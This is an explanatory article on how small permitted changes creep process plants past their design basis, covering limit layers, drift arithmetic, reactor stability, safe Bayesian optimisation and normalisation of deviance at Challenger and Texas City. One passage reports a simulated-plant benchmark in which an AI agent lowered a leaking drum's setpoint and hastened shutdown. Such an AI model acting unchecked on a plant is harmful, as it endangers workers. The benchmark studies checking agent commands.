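# Incremental creep of operating limits in process plants through small permitted changes

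## The limits of a process plant and who may move them

Incremental creep is the slow movement of a process plant away from the conditions its designers assumed, through changes each small enough for the plant's rules to permit. Process plants include refineries, chemical works and power stations, where people and automatic controllers hold temperatures, pressures, flows and levels near chosen values while material runs through the equipment. Engineers work out beforehand how hot or how full each vessel may get, and the site has rules about who may change what. Even when everyone follows these rules, small changes can add up to a large one that nobody assessed as a whole, known as a creeping change, which can take the plant outside the conditions those engineers examined.

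Suppose a reactor runs at 60 °C. Its controller may change the temperature setpoint, the temperature the heating system tries to maintain, by at most half a degree at a time. This step limit is sensible because a small change disturbs the plant very little and an operator can easily reverse it. The controller raises the setpoint by half a degree, the yield improves, and the controller repeats the move. After twenty moves the reactor runs at 70 °C. Every move obeyed the step limit, but that limit doesn't restrict the total change. Whether 70 °C is dangerous depends on the other limits around the setpoint and who may change them.

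### From the setpoint outwards

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) gives values for most of these limits in a simulated plant, built as a test bench for AI agents that do the work of plant operators. The plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a heated reactor, then separates the liquid in a distillation column. The chemistry is partly invented (real plants run this reaction in the gas phase and much hotter), and the trip values were assumed for the benchmark without a formal hazard study. The numbers are useful for seeing how the limits fit together but should not be used to run a real reactor. The simulated reactor normally runs at 335.74 K (about 63 °C) and 3.0 bar.

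The innermost value is the setpoint. A control loop compares the measured temperature with the setpoint once a minute and adjusts the heating. After the setpoint changes, the reactor temperature takes about ten minutes to settle and overshoots by about 6% of the change. Engineers like small changes partly because the overshoot is negligible, at about 0.03 degrees for a change of half a degree.

A setpoint has a permitted range with a fixed minimum and maximum. The simulated reactor's software rejects temperature setpoints outside 325 to 340 K and pressure setpoints outside 2.5 to 3.4 bar. The nearest equivalent in a real plant's paperwork is the operating limits. *Operating Limits*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), defines them as the values within which a plant should normally keep its process, usually for product quality or efficiency. Safety may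 also be a reason for the limits, but often it is not the main one.

The next limit is the alarm limit, the value at which the control system alerts an operator. Vyas and Mercangöz gave their plant 22 alarms and set the thresholds so that a warning comes before any protective action. An alarm does not change the process by itself. Alarm limits are also a poor guide to danger, because many plants set alarms for quality reasons. *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, by the consultants Jim Klein and Jim Thompson in Chemical Processing, lists as a common audit finding that plant staff present alarm settings when an auditor asks for safe limits.

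A trip is an automatic protective action that starts when a variable reaches a preset value. At 348 K the simulated plant cuts the reactor's heating and starts emergency cooling. It also has two pressure trips. At 4.00 bar it stops the heating and fully opens the hydrogen vents, and at 4.35 bar it also throttles the feed to 40% and shuts down. Trips normally belong to a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves separate from the ordinary controls, so that a faulty reading in the control system does not disable the protection.

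The safe operating limit lies beyond the trip and is the value past which the plant must not run. AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* bases it on the design limits of the equipment and the dynamics of the process. The equipment design limit is the pressure or temperature for which engineers built the vessel. The dynamics matter because a runaway reaction keeps heating after the trip has acted, so the limit must allow for that.

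Sources use these terms inconsistently. The glossary calls equipment design limits "safe upper and lower limits", which sounds like another name for safe operating limits but means something different. US regulations use only "operating limits" and "safe limits", and the Chemical Processing article warns that "safe operating limit" can suggest a limit was set for safety when it was set for another reason. Some plants keep a single list of limits without recording which kind each one is. One table can hold both kinds if it labels them, and staff need to know the difference because a process will sometimes exceed its operating limits. *Writing in the Margins* (2021), a conference paper on setting such limits, starts from this situation, where a plant has to know how far beyond normal it can tolerate running for a while.

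The outermost layer, the design basis, is the set of conditions and assumptions under which engineers analysed the plant and found it safe. The numerical limits depend on it, but a plant can leave its design basis without crossing any limit on an operator's screen. For example, engineers size a relief valve, which lets gas out of a vessel before the pressure can burst it, for gas arriving at a certain rate. If the reactor runs hotter than they assumed, the reaction makes gas faster, and the valve may be too small in an emergency, even though every earlier pressure reading was well inside its limit. For this reason, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the federal rule for US plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals, requires the employer to keep the design basis of the relief system on file alongside the safe limits for temperature, pressure, flow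 and composition.

The ranges and trips that matter most in the simulated plant are these:

| Variable | Permitted setpoint range | Trips |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 325–340 K | 348 K: heating off, emergency cooling on |
| Reactor pressure | 2.5–3.4 bar | 4.00 bar: heating off, vents open; 4.35 bar: plant stops |
| Liquid in reactor | 40–60 kmol | 20 kmol (low) and 72 kmol (high): heating off, flow out or feed stopped |
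| Column pressure | 0.90–1.12 bar | 1.35 bar: plant stops |
| Liquid in reflux drum | 16–40 kmol | 10.59 kmol (low) and 45.37 kmol (high): plant stops |

They come from version 1.0 of the simulator; version 1.1 alters some of the setpoint ranges.

### What a permitted range promises

The margin is the distance between the present value and a limit. Vyas and Mercangöz also express it as a fraction, (L − s) / (L − s₀), where L is the limit, s the present value and s₀ the normal value. The fraction is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. With the reactor's temperature setpoint at the top of its range and the trip as the limit, it is 8 / 12.26, or 0.65. With pressure at 3.4 bar and the first trip as the limit, it is 0.60. Whoever may move these setpoints can therefore use up more than a third of the margin on either variable without asking anyone.

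With the half-degree step limit, eight moves can take this reactor from 335.74 to 339.74 K. The software would reject a ninth because it would exceed the 340 K limit. The range limit therefore bounds this kind of creep, and the obvious reply to the worry is that engineers chose the range and must have been content with every point in it.

Vyas and Mercangöz do not make that promise for their own plant. They write that the setpoint limits define what an operator or agent may request, and that they "do not guarantee" a trajectory within safe operating limits. One of their trials shows why. The reflux drum, a vessel that collects condensed liquid at the top of the column, had sprung a leak. An AI agent whose commands faced no check beyond format and permitted range lowered the drum's level setpoint. The level loop duly drew more liquid out of a drum that was already losing it, and the plant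 shut down at about 23 minutes. With no agent at all it would have lasted until about 46. The new setpoint was inside its range, and it was the wrong one for a leaking drum. (Most of the study compares ways of checking such commands before the plant carries them out.)

The ranges are also hard to check in combination. The plant has eight setpoints with ranges, so setting each to its lowest or highest value gives 256 combinations, or corners, to examine, not counting different production rates or broken pumps. Vyas and Mercangöz tested their control loops with steps away from normal operation and back, which is a reasonable test of the loops but gives little information about the corners. A setting can creep within its range without harm if engineers have analysed the worst corner. But if they judged each range on its own, with everything else at its normal value, the ranges may permit a combination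 that nobody has examined.

### Who may move what

The supervisory controller chooses the setpoints, which are the targets that the lower-level control loops follow. In many plants this controller is an operator at a console, but it can also be an optimiser (a program that keeps recalculating the most profitable targets) or, in recent trials, an AI agent. The agent in the simulated plant may change setpoints within their ranges, change the feed rate, start standby pumps and request a few auxiliary operations such as emergency cooling. It may not retune the control loops, alter a trip value or bypass the protective system.

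Engineers and managers control the limits further out, and to change them they normally have to go through management of change, the formal review a plant requires before anyone alters equipment, procedures or limits. Under the US rule, the employer must settle the change's technical basis, its effect on safety and health, its duration, its effect on operating procedures, and who has to authorise it before the change is made. The employer must also tell the affected workers about the change and train them in it before the altered process starts up. The employer runs the review and approves the change. The regulator writes the rule and can inspect the records, but the rule does not require the regulator to approve each change.

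Change procedures can cover more than operating limits. *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion in the Scope*, a list written under a grant from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), includes process conditions and limits, controls, interlocks (the logic behind trips) and longer intervals between inspections. Guidance attached to the federal rule also includes changes to alarms. For trips, an industry standard quoted in the textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* requires a plant to have a procedure for documenting, reviewing and approving any change to the safety instrumented system other than a like-for-like replacement.

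The eCFR text defines that exception, "replacement in kind", as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Under the rule, replacing a worn valve with another that meets the same specification is not a change and needs no review, but fitting a valve in a different metal does need one.

A setpoint move inside its approved range also escapes review, but not as a replacement in kind, because no part has changed. The guidance attached to the rule defines change broadly enough to include "processing conditions", but says that operators must have the flexibility to keep operation safe within the established parameters. Only operation outside them needs review and approval. Reviewing every move would be impractical, since an operator may adjust dozens of setpoints in a shift. *Sources of Changes*, part of a 1993 US Energy Department standard, treats maintenance the same way. Design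 engineers may approve a "design envelope" in advance, such as a maximum number of plugged tubes in a heat exchanger, and maintenance staff may then make any change within it without a new evaluation. The same page warns that adjusting setpoints can adversely affect safety margins and response times.

Staff recognise that a review is due when they reach the edge of the approved range, so if nobody has set a limit, they have no signal to call for one. *Management of Change*, a 2001 bulletin from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), describes a 1998 refinery fire in Washington State. A storm had cut the power and left a large drum partly filled with hot, tarry oil. The staff had no written procedure for a partly filled drum, so they worked one out at a meeting with no engineer present. The outside of the drum felt cool and the sensors there read about 230 °F, against 800 °F for a typical full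 drum, but the core was still hot. When they opened the drum, the vapour caught fire and six people died. The CSB concluded that management of change should cover departures from normal operation as well as new hardware, with well-defined limits so that staff can recognise when to call for it. It repeated this advice in a later digest of accidents during startup and shutdown.

### Creeping settings and creeping limits

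Two kinds of creep follow from this division of authority. In the first, the settings move while the limits stay fixed, as in the reactor that goes from 335.74 to 339.74 K in half-degree steps. A supervisory controller makes the moves, often quickly, and no review takes place because none is required. The creep ends at the range limit, though a cumulative-change budget, which caps the total movement over many steps, could end it sooner.

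In the other, the limits themselves creep. For example, the engineers of the simulated plant might raise the top of the temperature range from 340 to 342 K because the column runs better that way, then to 344 K a year later and 346 K the year after that. Each request goes through management of change, and each time the reviewers see a rise of two degrees with the trip still above it. After three changes, the gap between the highest permitted setpoint and the trip has shrunk from 8 K to 2 K. Here people make the changes, gradually and with formal approval, and no outer range limit stops them because the range limit is what they are changing. Only a comparison with the design basis would show how far the limit has moved.

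OSHA evidently expects somebody to make that comparison. In a letter of interpretation, OSHA (2006) told a consultant that the original design, or design intent, is part of the basis on which a plant makes later changes, and that employers must keep records of changes to chemicals and equipment for the life of the process. Employers need to keep records of changes to procedures only until the next periodic revision of the plant's hazard analysis, which is five years at most. Operating limits are part of the operating procedures, so if a plant widens a range by rewriting a procedure without changing equipment, the record of why it did so may be gone before the next request.

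## How small permitted steps add up

Settings and limits creep by the same arithmetic. If the step limit is d, the net displacement after N moves, meaning the distance from the original value, is at most N × d. It reaches that maximum when every move is full size and in the same direction. With a step limit of 0.5 K, fourteen moves can shift a temperature setpoint by 7 K, and a hundred can shift it by 50 K.

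Most runs of moves fall short of the maximum because some moves undo others. If each move is a full step of size d, up or down with equal chance and independent of the others, the average displacement is zero, but any one plant's setpoint will rarely finish exactly where it started. The square of the displacement grows by d² per move on average, since independent moves are as likely to reinforce each other as to cancel. After N moves it averages N × d², so the typical displacement is d × √N. A hundred random moves of 0.5 K typically leave the setpoint about 5 K from its starting point, a tenth of the 50 K it would move if they were all in one direction.

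The formulas also give the number of steps that creep takes to cover a given distance. Moves that all go one way cover 7 K in 14 steps, while random moves take 14², or 196, steps on average to first reach 7 K from the start in either direction. Randomness therefore slows creep a great deal, but a random walk that goes on long enough will pass any distance.

Real sequences lie between these cases. If 55% of the half-degree moves go up and 45% go down, the setpoint rises by 5 K on average over 100 moves, with a typical scatter of about 5 K, so an observer could easily mistake the drift for chance. Over 2,500 moves, the average rise is 125 K and the scatter only 25 K. Even a weak upward bias eventually exceeds the scatter, because the average rise grows in proportion to the number of moves, N, while the scatter grows in proportion to √N. Plants often have such a bias, for instance when a hotter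 reactor gives a better yield.

### Which limit bounds the total

Halving the step limit d halves the displacement for a given number of moves, but a controller that is allowed to make twice as many moves can still reach the same point.

A rate limit, which caps the change per hour or per day, closes that loophole. With a limit of 0.5 K an hour, it doesn't matter whether the controller makes one move or fifty, but the setting can still move 12 K in a day and 84 K in a week. The main benefit of a rate limit is that it gives people time to notice the change. If trouble starts 6.5 K away, they have at least 13 hours, which helps only if somebody is watching the total change.

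| Limit | Example | Most that the setting can move from 350 K |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit | 0.5 K per move | 0.5 K × number of moves |
| Rate limit | 0.5 K per hour | 0.5 K × number of hours |
| Range limit | 345 to 355 K | 5 K, however many moves and hours |

Of the three limits, only the range limit bounds net displacement, because it restricts the setting's value no matter how the setting got there. The bound holds as long as the range does not change. The other two limits still protect the control loops from large or sudden jumps.

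### Drift in one direction at Indian Point 2

Confusing N with √N has led to errors in safety calculations. In early 1988 inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examined the maintenance programme at Indian Point 2, a nuclear power station in New York State. Its safety instruments' readings drifted slowly between calibrations, as is normal. Engineers allow for this drift by setting a trip short of the limit it protects, and they have to calculate how large the margin must be to cover the various errors.

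According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 89-68* (1989), the plant's engineers combined the errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so four errors of 1% each need a margin of 2%. This is the √N rule again, and it also assumes that the errors point in random directions. In several of the plant's measurement loops, however, the inspectors found drift that went the same way from each calibration to the next, and the plant was not tracking the direction. Four errors of 1% in the same direction add up to 4%, twice the margin that the formula provides. The NRC accepted the method for random errors but warned that with one-way drift it gives too small a margin, so a trip might act only after the process has passed its safety limit. The notice does not link this weakness in the calculations to any accident.

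Inspectors found a related error at the Zion station in Illinois, where some calculations allowed for 12 months of drift in instruments that technicians checked every 18 months. Drift over 18 months is about 22% larger than the 12-month allowance if it is random (a factor of √1.5), and 50% larger if it is steady and one-way.

When the NRC reviewed instrument drift as a generic safety issue, it made two fair points that make drift less worrying: regular surveillance finds and corrects it, which limits how far it can go, and in serious accidents most of the relevant process variables change so fast that a slightly misplaced trip point makes little difference to the timing. The first point doesn't carry over to creeping setpoints. Recalibration brings an instrument back towards its proper value (though at Oyster Creek, another station in the same notice, technicians could leave instruments at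 the upper edge of the calibration band). Nobody routinely does the same for a setpoint that has moved by permitted steps.

### Several settings at once

Creep can also involve several settings whose ranges engineers have checked only one at a time. Suppose three settings draw on the same cooling system, and each uses 40% of the spare cooling capacity at the end of its range. Each passes its own check with 60% of the spare capacity left. If the effects add, the three together need 120% of it. The settings can creep to the ends of their ranges in any order, and the step that uses up the last of the capacity passes the same single-setting check as the others.

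Zhou and Matias (2026), in *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors*, analyze a reactor that operators fill gradually while the reaction runs. Each feed may vary between zero and its own maximum. The cooling system also limits the feeds jointly, because the heat it has to remove must not exceed what it can remove at full flow. Some combinations of feeds can break this joint limit even though every feed is within its own range, and the reactor then cannot hold its temperature.

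The acceptable combinations of feeds also change during the batch, because the heat depends on how much unreacted material has built up in the vessel. A combination that was acceptable early on may be unacceptable an hour later, even though nobody has changed a feed. Zhou and Matias's controller manages this joint condition directly by reducing the feed when the temperature loop calls for more cooling than the plant can supply. In simulations, it finished batches about as fast as a much more elaborate predictive controller.

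### A reactor that fails on the fourteenth step

Small changes to even a single setting can together cross a boundary that is not apparent from any one step. For example, suppose an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction runs in a cooled tank at 350 K (77 °C). Its activation energy E, which measures how strongly the reaction speeds up with temperature, is 80 kJ/mol. The coolant is 8 K colder than the reactor. The heat-transfer capacity, or heat removed per degree of difference between the two, is fixed, and the reactant never runs short. A controller raises the setpoint by 0.5 K at a time, adjusting the coolant after each step until it again removes as much heat as the reaction releases.

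Each half-degree step increases the heat released by about 4%. Since the heat-transfer capacity is fixed, the temperature difference has to grow in the same proportion. At reactor temperature T it must be

ΔT = 8 × exp[(E/R) × (1/350 − 1/T)],

where R is the gas constant, 8.314 J/(mol K).

A balance between the two heat flows can still be unstable. Hold the coolant temperature constant and let the reactor warm slightly. For each degree of warming, heat removal rises by a fraction 1/ΔT of its present value, and heat release rises by a fraction E/(RT²). The two flows were equal to begin with, so the disturbance dies away only if 1/ΔT is larger than E/(RT²). Turned upside down, the condition is

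ΔT < RT²/E.

IChemE's *Chemical Reaction Safety Workshop*, a set of worked exercises from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, uses the same critical difference. For an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol and coolant at 15 °C, it comes to 7.2 K. (The exercise describes this as the minimum difference for stable running. When the heat-transfer capacity is fixed and the heat flows balance, it is the maximum.)

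The table shows the reactor at successively higher operating points. The last column gives the largest sudden rise in reactor temperature that would die away on its own if the coolant stayed at its present temperature.

| Steps | Setpoint (K) | Coolant (K) | ΔT (K) | RT²/E (K) | Largest rise that dies away (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 342.00 | 8.00 | 12.73 | 12.2 |
| 6 | 353 | 342.89 | 10.11 | 12.95 | 6.8 |
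| 10 | 355 | 343.22 | 11.78 | 13.10 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 356 | 343.28 | 12.72 | 13.17 | 1.0 |
| 13 | 356.5 | 343.29 | 13.206 | 13.208 | under 0.01 |
| 14 | 357 | 343.28 | 13.72 | 13.25 | none |

At 356.5 K the condition holds by about 0.002 K. At 357 K, the fourteenth step, it fails. The last column shows that the reactor's tolerance for disturbances had been shrinking with each step.

Operators could look for a clue in the coolant temperature. Over the first thirteen steps the reactor warms by 6.5 K and the coolant by only 1.3 K, but on the fourteenth the coolant has to get slightly colder for the reactor to run hotter. The drop is about a hundredth of a degree at first, too small to notice on a plant instrument. By the time the reactor reached 360 K, the coolant would be down to 342.8 K, low enough that a careful operator might question it.

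### What the temperature controller still protects

The reactor does not run away as soon as it reaches 357 K, because in normal service the temperature controller lowers the coolant temperature whenever the reactor warms. If it immediately lowers the coolant by g degrees for every degree of warming, heat removal rises 1 + g times as fast as it would with the coolant at a constant temperature, and the stability condition relaxes to ΔT < (1 + g) × RT²/E. With g = 1, the reactor at 357 K could tolerate a difference of 26.5 K, and it needs only 13.7 K. Real controllers act with some delay and have limited cooling available, but a good one will hold this reactor at 357 K, and later at 360 K, with a temperature trace that looks much as it did at 350 K.

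The creep matters once the feedback fails, for example because a coolant valve sticks or an operator switches the loop to manual. At the original 350 K, a disturbance of up to 12 K would still die away. At 357 K, the reactor settles at about 356 K after a slight fall in temperature, but a slight rise keeps growing. The growth is slow just past the boundary. In the time cooling alone would take to remove about 63% of a disturbance, a small rise grows by about 4% at 357 K and by about 32% at 360 K. The growth speeds up as the temperature climbs, and in this model nothing stops it because the reactant never runs out. A real plant would still have its high-temperature trip, but the setpoint would now be 7 K closer to it.

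The example's biggest simplification is its inexhaustible reactant, which can hide instability. Ball and Gray (2012), in *Thermal instability and runaway criteria*, object to safety criteria that rest on a heat balance alone. When reactant runs down, temperature and concentration can drive each other into growing oscillations that a heat balance cannot reveal. They recomputed a nitroglycerine reactor for which earlier researchers had used a heat balance to derive supposedly safe conditions. At the original flow rate, lowering the coolant below 257 K set off oscillations, although most operators would consider colder coolant the cautious choice. They also simulated a slow drift of 0.07 K a minute in the coolant temperature, at a flow of 8 litres a minute, and violent swings began whether the drift went up or down.

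Ball (2010), in *Oscillatory thermal instability and the Bhopal disaster*, found a similarly sharp threshold in a model of the storage tank at Bhopal in India, where a runaway reaction released toxic methyl isocyanate over the city in 1984. The model is stable with the surroundings at 286 K and stays stable as they warm slowly to 290.15 K, where a large oscillation begins. If the surroundings warmed from 286 K in half-degree steps, the ninth step would cross the threshold. Yet a heat-balance diagram drawn for surroundings at 292 K, above that threshold, shows the contents settling at about 305 K, safely below their boiling point of 312 K. The model treats part of the tank as a stirred reactor with water flowing in, and Ball had to estimate some of its values, so the threshold is less certain than two decimal places suggest. Warming was also only part of the cause at Bhopal, because the reaction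 started when water got into the tank.

### The argument from small steps

An engineer who approves the fourteenth step can give the same reason that served for the first thirteen. Written out in full, it goes:

1. The plant is safe at its original setting.
2. From any safe setting, a step of at most d leads to another safe setting.
3. Therefore every setting that the plant can reach by such steps is safe.

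The argument is ordinary mathematical induction, so the conclusion follows if both premises are true. In the reactor, if "safe" means stable with the coolant held constant, the premise about the starting point is true. The premise about steps is true for the first thirteen steps but false between 356.5 and 357 K, and one failure makes the argument unsound. The premise about steps must fail somewhere in any plant that can reach an unsafe setting by such steps. Otherwise, a thousand half-degree steps would prove that this reactor is safe at 850 K.

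The sorites paradox, traditionally credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides, has the same form. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so removing grains one at a time should always leave a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. The puzzle is hard because "heap" is vague and nobody can identify the grain that makes the difference. Some philosophers, the epistemicists, hold that such a grain exists but we cannot find out which it is. The reactor is an easier case because its boundary is exact, and anyone who knows the activation energy and the two temperatures can calculate it. An operator without that calculation is in much the same position as the epistemicists describe, because the boundary is sharp but the operator cannot tell where it is.

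A small step changes the plant only a little, which is partly why the premise about steps is tempting. The stability margin, which is the gap between RT²/E and ΔT, starts at 4.73 K, and each half-degree step removes between 0.28 and 0.47 K of it. No single loss is alarming, but the losses add up. The argument covers only whether each setting is safe, not how much margin is left. Thirteen successful steps do not show how much is left either, only that the boundary was not in the range already covered, and it could still be one step ahead.

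A sound version of the argument tracks the total margin used. If the margin falls by at most L for each degree the temperature rises, a step of size d from a setting with margin m is safe as long as L × d is no larger than m. N steps without a fresh measurement are safe as long as N × L × d is no larger than m. For this reactor, L = 1 is a valid bound between 350 and 357 K, so the starting margin guarantees in advance that nine half-degree steps are safe. Recalculating the margin after every step raises this to twelve. At 356 K only 0.46 K of margin remains and another half-degree step could use 0.5 K, so the rule does not allow a thirteenth step, although it would in fact have been just safe.

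The bound has to hold over the whole temperature range ahead. An engineer who estimated L from the first step alone would get about 0.57, because the margin falls more slowly at the start than it does later. The same rule would then allow a single jump of 8.3 K, to 358.3 K, well past the boundary.

### A safe set that grows by evidence

Safe Bayesian optimisation methods automate this kind of reasoning. They tune a system by trial and error while trying to avoid any harmful trial. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced the best-known method, SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). An unknown function f gives the performance of each possible setting, and a setting counts as safe if f is at least some threshold h. The user supplies a few settings known to be safe and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast f can change with the distance between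 settings.

If measurements were exact, SafeOpt could certify a new setting x whenever some safe setting x′ satisfied

f(x′) − L × (distance from x′ to x) ≥ h.

In other words, even if performance falls as fast as it can between x′ and x, it will still be above the threshold at x. Once the algorithm has tested a newly certified setting, it can use that setting to certify others. Because real measurements are noisy, SafeOpt replaces f(x′) with a cautious lower estimate from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best guess and an uncertainty for every setting. The algorithm only tries certified settings. Among those that might be the best or might help enlarge the certified set, it picks the one whose estimate is most uncertain.

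Sui and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions and with a probability that the user chooses, every trial stays above the threshold and the search eventually finds nearly the best setting it can safely reach. The search may never reach a better setting on the far side of an unsafe region, which is the right behaviour for a plant. The permitted steps still add up, but only as far as the measurements and the bound support, and they shrink towards zero near the threshold.

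Applying SafeOpt to a process plant takes some care. Sui and colleagues tested it on artificial functions, film recommendations and electrical stimulation for patients with spinal injuries. They considered only problems in which a trial does not alter the system, so a setting certified once stays certified. In a plant, a certified setting can become unsafe as equipment ages. If deposits in the example reactor's cooling jacket cut its heat transfer by 10%, the last stable half-degree setting would drop from 356.5 K to 355 K, and a reactor held at 356 K would then be at an unstable setting. The method also needs a measurement of safety itself. The reactor's controlled temperature cannot provide this, because the controller keeps it on target at stable and unstable settings alike. Someone would have to work out the stability margin from the coolant temperature and the chemistry.

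### When nobody knows the bound

SafeOpt's guarantee is only as reliable as the numbers the user supplies. Besides the Lipschitz constant, it needs a cap on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which goes into the cautious lower estimate. The norm roughly measures how large and how wiggly the function is. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that nobody currently knows how to derive such a cap from realistic engineering knowledge, except in trivial cases. To their knowledge, every existing implementation had used a rule of thumb instead, typically setting the width of the safety band to two, three or four times the model's uncertainty.

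They showed the danger of this by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with a known norm. With the band set at twice the uncertainty, 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. With a proper formula and the true norm, none did. They then kept the proper formula but set the norm at 2.5 instead of the true 10, and 1,338 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. In theory, at most 1% of runs, or about 100, should have done so. But a very large norm can make the safety band so wide that the algorithm cannot certify any new settings as safe and gets stuck.

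Fiedler and colleagues' remedy is to base safety only on the Lipschitz constant L and a cap on the measurement error. Their variant, LoSBO, certifies a new setting if the value measured at an earlier setting, minus the largest possible error and L times the distance between the two settings, still reaches the threshold. The safety proof is a short induction with the same structure as the argument from small steps, except that here the Lipschitz constant and the error cap justify the premise about steps. The statistical model only chooses which certified setting to try next, so a poor model can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. LoSBO gives up SafeOpt's guarantee of finding a good setting, although it performed well in their experiments.

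The Lipschitz constant is easier to interpret because it describes how sensitive the plant is to a change, but somebody still has to know its value. Fiedler and colleagues warn against estimating it during the search, because the trials needed for the estimate would also have to be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), a follow-up for control engineers, repeats the criticism of the norm and concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on the norm.

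Since then researchers have tried to estimate the norm from data. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, generate many random functions that fit the measurements so far and use their norms to set a cautious bound. They prove that the resulting search is safe with high probability, and they tested it on a real inverted pendulum. The proof assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random ones. That may be easier to accept than an arbitrary number, but it is still an assumption about an unknown function. Work on estimating the norm continues, for instance in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026), but other new methods, such as the one in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), still take the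 norm as known.

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, drop the bounds on both the norm and the Lipschitz constant. They note that the Lipschitz constant is usually as unknown as the norm, and that existing estimates of either are rules of thumb or give only statistical guarantees, which are weaker than the worst-case guarantees SafeOpt was designed to provide. They instead draw whole functions at random from a model of what the true function might look like, keep them consistent with the measurements, and treat the band that encloses them all as the range of possibilities. They used this method to tune the controller of a Furuta pendulum, a pendulum on a rotating arm, without any safety violations. The user now has to supply a model from which the true function could plausibly have come, and a function unlike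 anything in the model could still fall outside the band.

The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) suggests a sensitivity analysis or a simulation for users who need a Lipschitz constant. Process plants are better placed than most to do this. In the reactor example, the bound follows from the activation energy and the heat-transfer capacity, both of which engineers can measure before anyone changes the setpoint.

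## Normalisation of deviance in process plants

When nobody has calculated how far a plant's operating conditions can safely change, people tend to rely on experience. The last change did no harm, so the next one looks safe too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happens when the changes break a standard, and called it the normalisation of deviance. Her case was NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, killing all seven crew.

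### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage them, but for years engineers found eroded rings after flights, and NASA kept launching. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she first took this for rule-breaking by managers under pressure to keep to a schedule. After 13 months she checked the three most controversial "violations" against NASA's own procedures and found that all three had complied. In 1985, for example, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager waived it before each remaining flight that year. The presidential commission that investigated the accident thought he had ignored a ban on flying. But at NASA a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place and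 had allowed an exception.

Vaughan then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 and found the same five steps repeating:

1. Engineers find a sign of possible danger, such as an eroded ring.
2. NASA officially acknowledges the danger.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. NASA officially accepts the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

When engineers first accepted erosion, they set a figure for how much was tolerable, and a safe flight made that figure a precedent. They judged later damage against it, and the amount they would accept grew. Vaughan calls this "an incremental descent into poor judgment". The engineers who opposed the final launch had themselves accepted the erosion in their earlier analyses.

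The warning signs were also hard to read at the time. *System Effects*, Vaughan's later comparison of the two shuttle accidents, describes them as mixed, weak or routine. Sometimes a flight with damage was followed by one without, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some damage came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur, and once damage was frequent, it looked like normal performance. Senior managers saw little of the uncertainty, because a day of argument at the lowest level of review had been reduced to two pages and ten minutes by the time it reached them.

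AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) prefers the term "normalization of deviation". *New CCPS Guideline Book* (2016) defines it as a gradual erosion of performance standards caused by "increased tolerance of nonconformance". This definition is broader than Vaughan's five steps because it also covers departures that nobody reviewed. Both require a standard, a departure from it, and people who gradually stop seeing it as a departure. On the last element, Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes Vaughan as saying that behaviour outsiders consider deviant can become "normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation".

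### The tower at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators restarting a unit had overfilled its 170-foot tower, which separates raffinate, a hydrocarbon mixture, into light and heavy parts. Flammable liquid escaped through the relief valves and out of a vent stack, and its vapour caught fire.

The written procedure told operators to fill the tower until the level transmitter read 50%, about 6.5 feet of liquid. The transmitter covered only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet, so once the liquid rose above that, they had no ready way to tell how much the tower held. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) uses the control system's records to reconstruct the 19 start-ups from April 2000 to the accident, which is the last of them:

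| Event | In 19 start-ups |
|---|---|
| Level above the transmitter's range | 15 start-ups |
| Level above its range for more than an hour | 8 start-ups |
| Pressure above the alarm setting | 14 start-ups |
| Level above the high alarm | 65 times, over 50 hours in total |
| Level below the low alarm | 9 times, just over 5 hours in total |
| Level within range and pressure within its alarm limits | 1 start-up |

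Operators had exceeded the transmitter's range in 14 of 18 start-ups, not counting the one on the day of the accident. The level swung widely during start-up, and if the tower ran empty, the furnace that heated its contents could be badly damaged. Operators therefore kept the level high and often controlled the outlet valve by hand, although the procedure called for automatic control. Experienced operators passed these habits on. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the operators understood the danger of a low level but not of a high one.

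Little in BP's system would have corrected the departures from the start-up procedure. BP's list of safe operating limits had no upper limit for the level in this tower. A computer program that recorded excursions beyond set limits had no upper limit for the level either, and nobody had ever switched on its reports to managers. Supervisors and engineers could have looked up the start-up records but said they did not know about the departures, and BP investigated none of the 18 start-ups. Managers let operators mark steps of the procedure "not applicable" without a management-of-change review, yet certified the procedure as up to date every year.

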